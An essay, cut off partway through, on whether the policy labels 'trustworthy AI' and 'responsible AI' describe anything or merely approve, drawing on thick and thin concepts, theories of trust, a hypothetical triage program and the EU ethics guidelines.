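# "Trustworthy" and "responsible" AI: do the policy labels describe anything, or only approve?

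## Thick and thin evaluative words, and how to tell them apart

Governments, international bodies and companies use the labels "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" for artificial intelligence they consider acceptable, and for the ways of building and using it that they recommend. Both labels spread within a few years. Google and Microsoft each published AI principles in 2018, and in June 2022 Microsoft made public its "Responsible AI Standard", a collection of its internal rules. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), which the European Commission had appointed the year before, issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements for such systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, followed in May 2019 with a recommendation that included principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". In the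 United States, President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in December 2020. President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title.

All of these texts use "trustworthy" and "responsible" as praise. It is less clear whether they also use the words to describe, so that someone who calls a system trustworthy is making a claim about it that could be wrong. Philosophers developed a vocabulary for this difference long before anyone applied it to software, working from ordinary words for people and their actions.

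### Thick words and thin words

A thick word, such as "cruel" or "generous", both evaluates and describes. A thin word, such as "good" or "wrong", evaluates with little or no descriptive content. A word's descriptive content is what must be the case, apart from anyone's approval, for the word to apply. If a woman says that what her neighbour did was wrong, her listener learns that she condemns it but almost nothing about what happened. Had she said "cruel", the listener would also know that somebody suffered, and that the neighbour meant it or did not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the point with "selfish": many bad acts are not selfish, because a selfish act has to involve somebody putting herself ahead of others.

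The names come from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out the two features he gave such concepts. They are "world-guided", meaning that the facts determine where the word applies, so competent speakers can largely agree about a new case. They are also "action-guiding", because someone to whom such a word matters typically has a reason to act, for instance to prevent a treachery or imitate a brave deed. Thin concepts, in Williams's view, only guide action.

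Many philosophers reject that last step. Moral realists think there are facts about what is good, and that these facts determine whether "good" is used correctly, just as other facts do for "cruel". This is a serious objection in ethical theory, but it does little to help anyone interpret a label. Even if the realists are right, a person told only that a thing is good has not learned which facts make it good.

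Some evidence supports the action-guiding half of the account. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act*, Willemsen and Martens told 400 people about Sally, who is listing points for and against an option and writes that taking it "would be" cruel, good, or some other single word. Participants judged how far this would count with her, from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favour). Positive thin words averaged 2.81 and positive thick words 2.39, while negative thin words averaged −2.29 and negative thick words −2.43. The four words meant as neutral descriptions ("pragmatic", "uncommon", "ordinary" and "conventional") averaged 1.11, which is rather high, perhaps because "pragmatic" is already mildly approving.

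Willemsen and Martens also list "trustworthy" as a typical thick word, alongside "rude", "cruel" and "courageous", though they did not test it. This seems right when the word is applied to people. A trustworthy friend keeps secrets and turns up when she said she would, and a friend who does neither is not trustworthy, however much we like her. If "trustworthy" turns out to be thin when applied to AI, then it has lost descriptive content that it has when applied to people.

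R. M. Hare drew an earlier version of the distinction in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words. He later proposed telling them apart by changing either a word's evaluation or its description and seeing which change confuses listeners. Ebenezer Scrooge could say "generous" with contempt and be understood, but if he called his own hoarding generous, people would think he had not learned the word. The description is therefore "more firmly attached" to "generous" than the praise is. For "right", the evaluation is more firmly attached, since people have long disagreed about which acts are right but agree that to call an act right is to favour it.

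One of two disputes in the later literature is over whether the evaluation belongs to a thick word's meaning or only to its use. On the first view, "cruel" contains badness much as "bachelor" contains being unmarried. On the second, a statement containing "cruel" can be true whatever anyone thinks of cruelty, and listeners recognize the condemnation because speakers nearly always intend it. "Chaste" is a good test case because people who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint tend to avoid the word, even in a question such as "Is Isolde chaste?", which asserts nothing about her. Their reluctance is hard to explain if the praise is just one of the conditions for the sentence to be true, although defenders of that view have offered explanations.

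The other dispute is over whether thick and thin words differ in kind or only in degree. In 1987 Samuel Scheffler pointed to "just", "fair", "impartial", "autonomy" and "consent", which describe more than "good" does and less than "cruel". Williams later granted that an important class of concepts lies in between, and "responsible" may well belong there. Neither dispute needs to be settled before we examine a label, since both sides accept that "cruel" describes something as well as evaluating it, and critics find no such description in the AI labels.

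### How a word loses its description

Words move along this scale. In *The Death of Words*, a short *Spectator* article, C. S. Lewis (1944) described how a word can start as a description and end as a compliment. In this change, which we can call drift, a word loses its descriptive content and keeps only its praise or blame. People already knew that terms of abuse often begin as plain descriptions. "Villain", for example, once gave a man's legal status. Lewis added that the same thing happens to terms of praise, and his main example was "gentleman".

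"Gentleman" at first referred to a man's social and heraldic status. Whether a man called Snooks was a gentleman was then nearly as easy to settle as whether he was a barrister, even for someone who disliked him. But people admired gentlemen, or at least the conduct they hoped for from them, and began to say that conduct was what counted. They would not call a man with a coat of arms a gentleman if he cheated his tailor, but they might call an honest clerk one. By about 1904, on Lewis's account, the question of whether Snooks was a gentleman had no answer, because the qualities the word was used to praise changed from moment to moment even in a single speaker's mind.

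For Lewis, adding "real" or "true" to a word was a sign that it was losing its meaning. While "gentleman" had a clear meaning, it was enough to say that Snooks was one. When people started to say "a real gentleman", they were admitting that "gentleman" alone no longer picked out what they wanted to praise. He also noticed that the people who damage a word are those who value it. "Gentleman" lost its meaning because its admirers, rather than people who hated the gentry, insisted that it meant something finer than having a coat of arms.

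Lewis saw the same thing starting to happen to "Christian". He had said that certain people were not Christians, meaning that they did not profess the doctrines, and a critic asked how he could know that without reading their hearts. Lewis conceded that the critic's sense of the word was deeper and more important, but objected that no human observer can tell to whom it applies. This is a strong argument against much well-meant talk about what a word "really" demands, because the standard for a word can be raised so far that the word no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

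He said this happens because most people are keener to express likes and dislikes than to describe things. He returned to the point in a later book, *Studies in Words*, in a passage Brenton Dickieson quotes in *Five Words We Should Banish from our Vocabulary*, a post on his blog A Pilgrim in Narnia. There he describes how a word becomes less descriptive and more evaluative. For a while it still hints at the sort of goodness or badness in question, and so still sounds informative, but it ends up as one more synonym for "good" or "bad". He also mentions that people seize on a word for its "selling quality", for commercial and political reasons.

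The warning sign is probably less reliable than Lewis thought. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, discuss nouns that have a descriptive sense and, independently of it, an ideal attached. Their example is a philosopher who spends all his spare time repairing things, so that people call him a "true mechanic" although he has never worked in a garage. "Mechanic" still has a descriptive sense, since one can ask who is employed as a mechanic and get an answer. So an added "true" shows that speakers have an ideal in mind besides the description, but the word may well keep its descriptive sense.

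The same researchers counted how often "truly" and "really" stand before 45 adjectives in a large corpus of American English. They wanted a way to recognise evaluative adjectives and were not testing Lewis's claim, but their figures are relevant to it. Per thousand uses, "really" came before thin adjectives about 14 times, before moral thick ones such as "honest" and "cruel" 3.7 times, and before purely descriptive ones 2.1 times. For "truly" the figures were 1.7, 1.1 and 0.05. Both intensifiers were therefore most common before thin adjectives, as Lewis would have expected. "Very", which Reuter and colleagues used as a control, showed no such pattern. But "truly" came before "courageous" far more often than before "good" (2.7 times per thousand against 0.2), and "courageous" is surely not the emptier word. A phrase like "truly responsible AI" is therefore a reason to ask what plain "responsible"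 was supposed to mean, but the intensifier alone doesn't show whether the word describes anything.

Drift takes description away from a word, but speakers can also put a new description in. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson studied how they do this in his 1938 article "Persuasive Definitions". A persuasive definition attaches a new description to a word so that the word's existing praise or blame passes to something else. Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, and in time the word became a compliment. Then a speaker who valued imagination more than reading announced that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. He was trying to redirect his neighbours' admiration, not report how they used the word. If they accepted his definition, they would start to admire sensitive people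 and stop admiring the merely well read.

Stevenson noticed that persuasive definitions often use the words "real" and "true", which make a recommendation sound like a finding. But a persuasive definition need not be deceptive, and it can give a word more descriptive content than it had before. If a committee defines "trustworthy" as meeting certain listed requirements, people may be able to check whether a system is trustworthy in that sense. They can also ask whether meeting those requirements justifies the trust people already associated with the word.

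### Four questions to put to a label

Out of this material come four questions that help to show whether a label describes or only approves.

1. What does the label rule out?
2. Can people who disagree about merits agree whether it applies?
3. Could another word of praise replace it without loss?
4. Can one apply it and withhold approval?

The first three tests come from Lewis. The first is whether the word rules anything out. Lewis observed that politicians who spoke of "Christian moral standards" often had nothing in mind that distinguished Christian morality from Confucian or Stoic morality, or from that of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The второй test is replacement, which asks whether another approving word would do as well. Lewis added that "civilised", "modern", "democratic" or "enlightened" would have served these speakers equally well. The third test is agreement, which asks whether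 people with opposite attitudes can agree on where the word applies. In the old days, a man who despised the gentry and a man who revered them could consult the same record and agree on whether Snooks was a gentleman.

The agreement test needs a qualification, which comes from an argument by John McDowell that Williams adopted. McDowell thought that an outsider with no idea why a community values chastity would misjudge the next case even if she had memorised every case in which its members say "chaste", because only the point of valuing chastity connects the cases. Williams allowed that an anthropologist can apply the word correctly if she grasps that point in imagination. The test is therefore only whether people who understand what a word is for can agree on when it applies, even if they do not share the values behind it.

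The remaining question, about withholding approval, comes from the dispute over meaning and use. Philosophers of language test whether something is part of what a speaker literally said by checking whether she can take it back without contradicting herself. "There is the door, but I am not saying you should leave" is odd but consistent, whereas "Tom is a bachelor, but I am not saying he is unmarried" is contradictory. The same test applies when someone calls Tom rude and adds that she means nothing negative by it. If that is consistent, she has described him and withdrawn only the blame.

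Philosophers long answered such questions from their own feeling for the language. For *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead surveyed native English speakers, analysing answers from 779 after excluding 89 who failed a short training on the word "contradict". In each sentence, a speaker conveyed something and then took it back, and participants rated whether she contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The study tested six negative thick words ("cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish", "vicious") and six positive ones ("compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest", "virtuous"). Some groups saw these words applied to a person's behaviour, and others saw them applied to her character. Three more groups rated ordinary sentences for comparison.

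| What the speaker took back | Mean rating for contradiction |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning (it is a couch, but not furniture) | 7.33 |
| Blame, with a negative word for behaviour | 7.29 |
| Blame, with a negative word for character | 7.21 |
| Praise, with a positive word for character | 6.22 |
| Praise, with a positive word for behaviour | 5.98 |
| A standing hint (she ate some cookies, but perhaps all) | 3.04 |
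| A hint that depends on the situation (good-value chocolate, but we need not buy it) | 2.70 |

People found taking back the blame in "rude" or "cruel" about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture. Taking back praise seemed less contradictory, and every positive word scored below its negative partner. The difference is real but moderate, between 1 and 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, and the two sets overlap, since "compassionate" behaviour scored 6.60 and "cowardly" behaviour 6.45. "Honest" scored lowest of the twelve words, at 5.12 for behaviour. Even that is far above the scores for sentences in which the speaker withdrew something only hinted at, so it would be wrong to conclude that the praise is optional.

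Willemsen and Reuter consider two explanations. The first is that people can readily think of cases in which a virtue is bad, such as honesty that is unkind or has bad motives, but can't easily think of an act that was too cruel and therefore good. Participants took longer over the positive words (7.5 seconds on average against 6.6, for behaviour), which would fit if they were searching for such cases. But this explanation works much better for single acts than for character, since honesty as a character trait surely does more good than harm, and the difference appeared for character as well. The second explanation is social. Calling somebody cruel damages her reputation, so listeners may be unwilling to let a speaker take back the criticism, while an unmeant compliment hurts nobody. Participants may then have used the contradiction scale to express disapproval of the speaker for taking it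 back. Willemsen and Reuter had no direct evidence for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the matter under-explored.

The twelve words tested did not include "trustworthy" or "responsible", although "honest" is fairly close in meaning. The experiment also measured how easily speakers can remove a word's praise and keep its description, which is the opposite of drift, where a word loses its description and keeps its praise. So these results give no reason to think that words of praise are more prone to drift than words of blame.

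A speaker who can apply a label while withholding approval is not necessarily using it to describe something. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found that the evaluation in "good" is easier to cancel than the evaluation in "bad", although both words are thin, and whatever remains of "good" without the praise is not a description. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* likewise found that a word's emotional charge predicts how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation. With a positive label, then, one also has to ask what the speaker is still claiming once the approval is withdrawn.

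### "Cruel", "good" and "gentleman"

"Cruel" rules out a great deal. Burgling an empty house or forging a will may be wicked without being cruel. No general word of blame could replace "cruel" without loss, because "bad" would leave out the suffering. Agreeing on the facts may not settle whether the word applies. The governor of a harsh prison and his critics may agree about every hour of solitary confinement and still disagree about calling it "cruel", since he will prefer "strict". But they share a fairly definite idea of what would decide the matter: how much the prisoners suffer, whether the suffering is needed for anything, and whether the governor minds. In the experiment, calling behaviour "cruel" while withholding blame scored 8.05, the highest of all the thick words and almost the same as calling something a couch but not furniture. The answer to the last question is therefore "no"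 even for a model thick word, so a "no" does not by itself show that a label is thin.

"Good" describes even less. On its own, it rules out only what the speaker does not favour. A listener does learn something from "a good knife", but mostly from the word "knife". People with different values will apply "good" to different things, and they have no shared record to check. Replacing it with "fine" or "excellent" changes only how strongly the speaker approves, and if she withdraws her approval, her statement has no content left.

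With "gentleman" everything depends on the date. In the heraldic sense it ruled out the yeoman and the shopkeeper; friend and enemy could agree about Snooks; "worthy" would have been no substitute; and one could call a man a gentleman and a scoundrel in the same breath. By 1904, if Lewis is right, each of these answers had changed, and "a decent sort" would have done the same work. That later use is a case of thin approval: a seemingly descriptive label by which a speaker conveys little more than that something is good or acceptable. (Since then the word has picked up a modest description again. "The gentleman at the counter" is a polite way to say which customer, and he may be behaving abominably.)

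The example shows that the questions test how a word is used at a particular time and in a particular kind of document, so a dictionary cannot answer them. "Trustworthy" may be thick in a reference for a nanny, thin in a press release, and thick again in a technical standard that spells out what a product must do. The best evidence of descriptive content is what a label rules out and whether some other compliment could replace it. Disagreement about where the label applies, or difficulty in withholding the praise, is weaker evidence because it may have other causes. The answers therefore cannot simply be added up into a score.

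### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

Critics of a policy label often call it vague when they mean that it doesn't describe anything. A vague word has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring them again would not settle the question. But "tall" still describes, since it rules out a man of a metre and a half, and people can use it without approving of height. A thin word lacks a description, so sharper boundaries would not help.

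An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place to keep money, and the word is clear once we know which the speaker intends. Ambiguity can look like thinness while a word is changing meaning. At some point in the nineteenth century, "gentleman" presumably had both its heraldic and its moral sense, and two people who argued about whether Snooks was a gentleman may each have been right in their own sense. Asking which sense the speaker means settles the ambiguity, but only if she has a particular sense in mind.

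The evaluative concepts hardest to tell apart from thin ones are those the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested" in a 1956 article. Democracy was one of his examples. One person judges a country's democracy by whether the majority can choose and dismiss its government, another by whether every citizen has an equal chance of reaching high office, and a third by how far citizens take part in public life at all levels. Gallie thought it reasonable that they argue without end. In his account, such a concept expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently, and its standards may change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept. Gallie also required that the rivals look back to a common exemplar, which for democracy was a long tradition of revolt and reform against inequality. Without one, he saw no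 reason to say that they were arguing about the same thing.

A word like "democratic" scores poorly on agreement but is not thin. Each of the three people can say what it rules out on his reading, and a country could fail all three tests. Someone who defends "trustworthy AI" can therefore fairly answer that disagreement over the phrase proves nothing, since the best political words are disputed too. But the defender must then say what each rival reading excludes and identify the exemplar that the rivals share. That exemplar could be a trustworthy doctor or a trustworthy bridge, and people trust doctors and bridges in different ways.

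## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy at all

A patient who trusts her doctor expects him to diagnose her correctly and to act in her interest. If she learns that he chose a drug because its maker paid him, she will feel betrayed even if the drug worked. People who cross a bridge every day only expect it to stay up. Philosophers call their attitude to the bridge reliance, which means acting on the assumption that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call the "extra factor".

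Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whatever makes somebody deserve it. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. A poll showing that most people trust a product is therefore weak evidence that the product deserves their trust.

### What the word describes in people

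The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust" began much of the modern debate, argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he never walked for their sake. Goodwill is hard for an observer to check, because a selfish person who expects to be watched behaves the same way as a kind one. The best evidence is how someone acts when they could let others down unnoticed, and observers seldom have it.

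Russell Hardin, a political theorist, based trust on interest rather than goodwill. On his account, I can trust you if you have a reason of your own to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest", since your interest contains mine. An observer can look into this without knowing how the trusted person feels, by asking whether the two will deal with each other again and what that person would lose by cheating. But Hardin's account suggests that a shopkeeper who starts to cheat on the day she decides to leave town was trustworthy until then, while many people would say she never was.

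In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Katherine Hawley argues that a trustworthy person keeps her commitments and avoids taking on ones she cannot meet, whatever her motives. To judge this, an observer needs a list of the commitments and a record of what happened. The list is hard to compile because people take on many commitments without announcing them, as a doctor does by being a doctor. The standard is also awkward because somebody who promises hardly anything can do very well on it.

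Onora O'Neill's account of trustworthiness suits an inspector best. She looks for competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. An inspector can test a person's competence, check their honesty by comparing what they said with the facts, and judge their reliability from their record over time. O'Neill also thinks we should want well-placed trust, not simply more trust.

These accounts disagree about why people are trustworthy far more than about who is. A babysitter who leaves the children alone and lies about it is untrustworthy on all of them. Replacing "trustworthy" with "charming" or "admirable" in a babysitter's reference would lose information. People can also use the word without approving, as when police who arrest a burglar and his lookout agree that the lookout was trustworthy. The ordinary word is therefore thick, as Willemsen and Martens supposed.

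Calling someone trustworthy is incomplete until we know what they are trustworthy for. Durán and Pozzi point out that one may trust a physician with prescriptions but not with car repairs. In the usual scheme, which Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, takes from Philip Nickel and colleagues, somebody is trustworthy for a certain person with regard to a certain task. When a reference calls a nanny trustworthy, the context makes clear who would be relying on her and for what. The phrase "trustworthy AI" doesn't specify either.

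### The category objection

Several philosophers think that filling in the places would not help, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out their argument in order to answer it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or adheres to moral obligations towards her.
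2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, calling an AI system "untrustworthy" is as confused as calling it "trustworthy". Zanotti and colleagues compare the mistake to giving colours to numbers. If the argument works, neither the company selling a biased system nor its critics can properly describe it in these terms.

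The best-known version of the objection that AI cannot be trustworthy comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that if an untrustworthy government or corporation acquires good, robust AI, the technology will only make its misconduct more effective.

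The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), she describes AI as a set of software development techniques and "not a thing to be trusted". She sees trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She also argues on her website that we should not need to trust AI, because if engineers build it for accountability, we will know who is at fault when something goes wrong. This argument would hold even if a machine could make promises, but it is about what we should want and does not show that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is meaningless.

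Mark Ryan's 2020 article "In AI We Trust" gives the most systematic argument that AI cannot be trustworthy. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups and tests AI against each. Affective theories require goodwill, which a machine does not have. Normative theories require someone who ought to do what we trust them to do and whom we can blame if they don't, and a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. Rational theories require only a prediction that the trusted party will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He therefore recommends the term "reliable AI" instead.

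These arguments predate the guidelines they are used against. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces them to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people get knowledge from one another. Its standard view rests on three ideas. Baier held that trust can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Hardin noted in 1993 that anyone who trusts another person risks that person abusing the discretion they have been given. Karen Jones concluded in 1996 that trust is not an attitude we can take towards machinery, and she called her computer and an old car reliable rather than trustworthy.

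This history explains why the objection seems obvious to philosophers of trust and pedantic to almost everyone else. It also reveals a weakness: philosophers built these theories by thinking about friends, doctors and colleagues, so the theories unsurprisingly leave out machines. Freiman concedes that this human-centred approach can seem outdated but thinks there may be good reason to keep it. If we treat a system as a moral agent, we may blame it for harm and fail to examine the people who designed, bought and audited it.

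### Whether the premises hold

Some philosophers deny the second premise and attribute some agency to machines. Durán and Pozzi report the argument of Georg Starke and colleagues, who start from a type of Berlin door key that a tenant cannot remove without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule of the house, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a weak sense, and they think AI systems qualify at least as well. On this view, a system that discriminates gives us less reason to trust its "intentions". But agency in this sense seems too weak to make a system trustworthy. Agency was required because trustworthiness involves responsibility, and nobody blames a key or asks it to explain itself. Future machines might have agency in a fuller sense, but Zanotti and colleagues treat that as conjecture and accept the premise for present systems.

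The first premise is easier to doubt. People say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist, as Zanotti and colleagues observe, so everyday speech does not separate the two words. Other writers cite guide dogs, artificial limbs and institutions as things that people trust. Durán and Pozzi themselves see little difficulty in calling the World Health Organization trustworthy because it puts global public health first. The organisation feels no goodwill towards anyone, although the people in it may. A defender of the premise can reply that we speak loosely about scales and indirectly about institutions. But philosophers disagree about which relationships are cases of trust, so they have no agreed cases on which to test that reply.

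Even if the premise is true of "trustworthy" as applied to people, it doesn't follow that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense. "Healthy" applies first to living things, but we also call a diet healthy because of what it does to those who eat it. "Trustworthy AI" could have a derived sense of this kind, or be a metaphor, as Zanotti and colleagues suggest in passing. The objection does show that we can't assume the word describes AI systems in the way it describes people. Someone who calls a system trustworthy therefore has to say what she means, and there are three main candidates.

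### Reliability, people, or a new kind of trust

The simplest reading is that "trustworthy" means reliable. Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item will perform its required function under given conditions for a stated time, a definition Bareis quotes from Nickel and colleagues. On this reading the phrase has plenty of descriptive content, but "reliable" could replace "trustworthy". The change would remove only a suggestion of moral character that the machine does not have, which Ryan would consider an improvement.

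Andrea Ferrario and colleagues have tried to distinguish trust from reliability without appealing to goodwill. In their account, a physician at first checks a medical system's recommendations and keeps revising her opinion of it. She trusts the system once she relies on it without checking. Durán and Pozzi object that mere reliance doesn't need constant checking either, and few of us inspect a light switch before we press it. In any case, this "simple trust" is a fact about the physician, since a busy or careless one might stop checking a bad system within a week.

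Durán has his own theory of how we can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody can follow, which he calls computational reliabilism. Its indicators of reliability are the system's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and whether its results survive debate among experts. For example, when software from the company BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them. The 2025 survey acknowledges two limits of the theory. A system can count as reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy, and nobody knows how many indicators are enough.

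The phrase can also be read as shorthand for the people and institutions around the system. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Margit Sutrop has defended the same analysis for AI. Rieder, Simon and Wong discuss what would make the notion workable in *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, and Freiman reports that they find trust in AI plausible only if it includes the humans involved. This reading fully answers the category objection, because companies and hospitals can make commitments and break them. It also fits Metzinger's complaint about good technology in bad hands.

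The view that trusting an AI system means trusting its makers has a weakness, because makers cannot always foresee what their systems will do, particularly when a system keeps learning after release. Durán and Pozzi question how far a misdiagnosis in such cases is a breach of trust by the engineers. Nickel's more recent work offers a compromise. A physician who lets software estimate which surgical patients will need intensive care gives it some of her own discretion. She expects the software to work as it should, but its developers are responsible for making sure it does. Critics reply that she seems to be trusting the developers after all, and Nickel leaves that question open.

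Zanotti and colleagues prefer to recognise a separate kind of trust for AI. They begin by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is supposed to be useful for, rather than looking for a theory that covers both people and machines. Drawing on the EU guidelines, they answer that it groups reliability with ethical matters such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. On their account, trust in people and trust in AI both require reliability and something more, and both matter when somebody is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. The additional requirement may be goodwill in people, while in AI it is a set of ethical constraints on how people build and use the system.

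Their main example is software for detecting skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. The example supports them less than they suppose, since a program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for dark-skinned patients. Their questions about who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and how far a treatment plan should depend on the program's output are stronger, because no accuracy figure could answer them.

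They expect critics to say that they have stretched the word, and reply that they have deliberately introduced a second concept. They think AI needs its own concept of trust, though lifts and thermostats do not, because AI systems act more autonomously and opaquely and increasingly influence decisions with large effects on people's lives. This is a fair defence, but it makes their proposal a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* openly treats the matter as "conceptual engineering", the design of concepts for a purpose. Its tests for an extended concept of trust include whether it keeps trust distinct from reliance and whether it fits people's emotional reactions. A concept that lists fairness and transparency easily passes the first test but less clearly passes the second, because a list of properties does not explain why anyone would feel betrayed.

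### A triage program under each reading

A hypothetical program ranks patients by urgency as they arrive in an emergency department. In one month, it ranked as urgent 960 of the 1,000 patients who turned out to need urgent care. Nurses working alone would have caught about 920. But of the 100 who described their symptoms through an interpreter, the program caught only 80, and the manufacturer knew about this weakness before the sale. Is the program trustworthy?

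| What "trustworthy" means | What an inspector would check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program has goodwill or keeps its own commitments | Nothing, since it has neither | The word does not apply |
| The program is reliable | The share of urgent cases it catches, in stated conditions over a stated time | It passes if the target is 95% |
| Staff rely on it without monitoring | Whether the nurses still check its rankings | It depends on the nurses |
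| The people and institutions behind it deserve trust | Whether the maker disclosed the weakness, what the hospital did about it, and who answers for mistakes | It depends on the maker and the hospital |
| It meets the ethical standards of a separate kind of trust | Reliability, and also results for different groups, human oversight and transparency | It fails on fairness, with 80% against about 98% for everyone else |

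If the maker told the hospital about the problem, and a nurse now reassesses everyone who needs an interpreter, the institutions look trustworthy even though the program is still unfair. If the maker kept quiet, they don't, although the code is the same. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every number here and disagree about whether the program is trustworthy. They might only be using the word in different senses, though their dispute would look like a clash of values.

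An engineer could correctly object that the program is unreliable for people who need an interpreter, but she would then be measuring reliability separately for each group, probably because she cares about fairness. Even plain reliability requires choices of this sort. A program that ranked everybody as urgent would never miss an urgent patient, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Someone also has to decide whether "stated conditions" include a night in the middle of a flu epidemic.

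All of these readings except the literal one give an inspector something to check. So the category objection, even if it succeeds, does not show that the label is thin. A label becomes thin when its user doesn't choose a reading, or switches readings whenever a check turns out badly.

### What guidelines mean by trust

In *Trust in AI Ethics*, Reinhardt (2023) summarises her analysis of about 120 sets of AI guidelines. Nearly all of those that mention trust treat it as something good that people should build, and only a few warn against trusting too much. The guidelines differ on whose trust is wanted. Some mean the public's, while those from companies and business associations tend to mean their customers'. They also differ on who or what should be trusted, and they mix trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology.

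The guidelines tie trustworthiness to transparency in particular, but also to reliability, safety, traceability, human oversight, compliance with the law, privacy, non-discrimination and environmental well-being. No single principle appears in all the guidelines. Reinhardt concludes that AI ethics overloads the notion of trustworthiness and turns it into a buzzword that nobody can operationalise, meaning that nobody can state which observations would decide whether it applies. Bareis also complains that the EU's regulatory texts never define trust.

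Reinhardt's evidence suggests that "trustworthy" has too much descriptive content, because different guidelines attach different criteria to it, whereas "good" has too little. Either way, readers may not learn what a system is like. A company whose system meets half of the criteria can call it trustworthy without saying which half. But Reinhardt's finding concerns the guidelines taken together. Each of the 120 documents could still have a definite list of its own, even though they don't agree on one.

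Reinhardt also argues that we need trust only where we are uncertain and have something to lose, so transparency, which the guidelines recommend as a way to build trust, reduces the need for it. The paradox is milder for trustworthiness, since a hospital that publishes its program's errors may deserve more trust because it asks people to take less on trust. She suggests, and Bryson would presumably agree, that we may need institutionalised distrust, such as mandatory audits, more than additional trust.

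The word "trustworthy" now looks unlikely to be replaced. Freiman expects the call for "reliable AI" to fail because the AI world is too large to follow philosophers' usage. Isaac, in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, also thinks the terminology is too entrenched to change, and wants people who use it to state what they mean. *The epistemologies of trust* defends the variety of meanings, arguing that the word "trust" lets people with four different outlooks work on a common problem. Some want to measure trust, some see a social contract, some ask who holds power, and some want practical ways of verifying things. That may be a good reason for a conference to keep the word, but it is less help to the manufacturer of the triage program. If its engineers could catch more of the interpreter patients only by sending more false alarms to the front of the queue, other people would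 wait longer. Reinhardt found that the guidelines rarely discuss which principle should give way in such a conflict.

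## What the EU guidelines put under the word "trustworthy"

In the EU guidelines, the HLEG tried to give "trustworthy" one definite list of criteria. The list has four levels, each meant to be more specific than the one above it: three broad components, four ethical principles, seven requirements, and a set of questions that a developer can answer about a particular system.

### Components, principles and requirements

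The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. According to Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a lawful system complies with all applicable laws, an ethical one adheres to ethical principles and values, and a robust one is technically and socially sound, since even well-meant systems can cause harm by accident. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient, so an accurate program that breaks data protection law is not trustworthy. It gave guidance only on ethics and robustness, and left lawfulness to the law. "Ethical" describes little more than "good" does, so at this level the definition excludes little beyond illegal and badly built systems.

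The four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation on 18 December 2018, had five. They came from AI4People, a project whose report was written by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the group, and colleagues. Four of the five were older principles of medical ethics. The final version dropped "beneficence", which the draft explained as "do good". This removed little descriptive content from the definition, because a requirement to do good rules out almost nothing that "ethical" did not already rule out.

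The seven requirements are:

1. human agency and oversight (people can make informed decisions and supervise the system)
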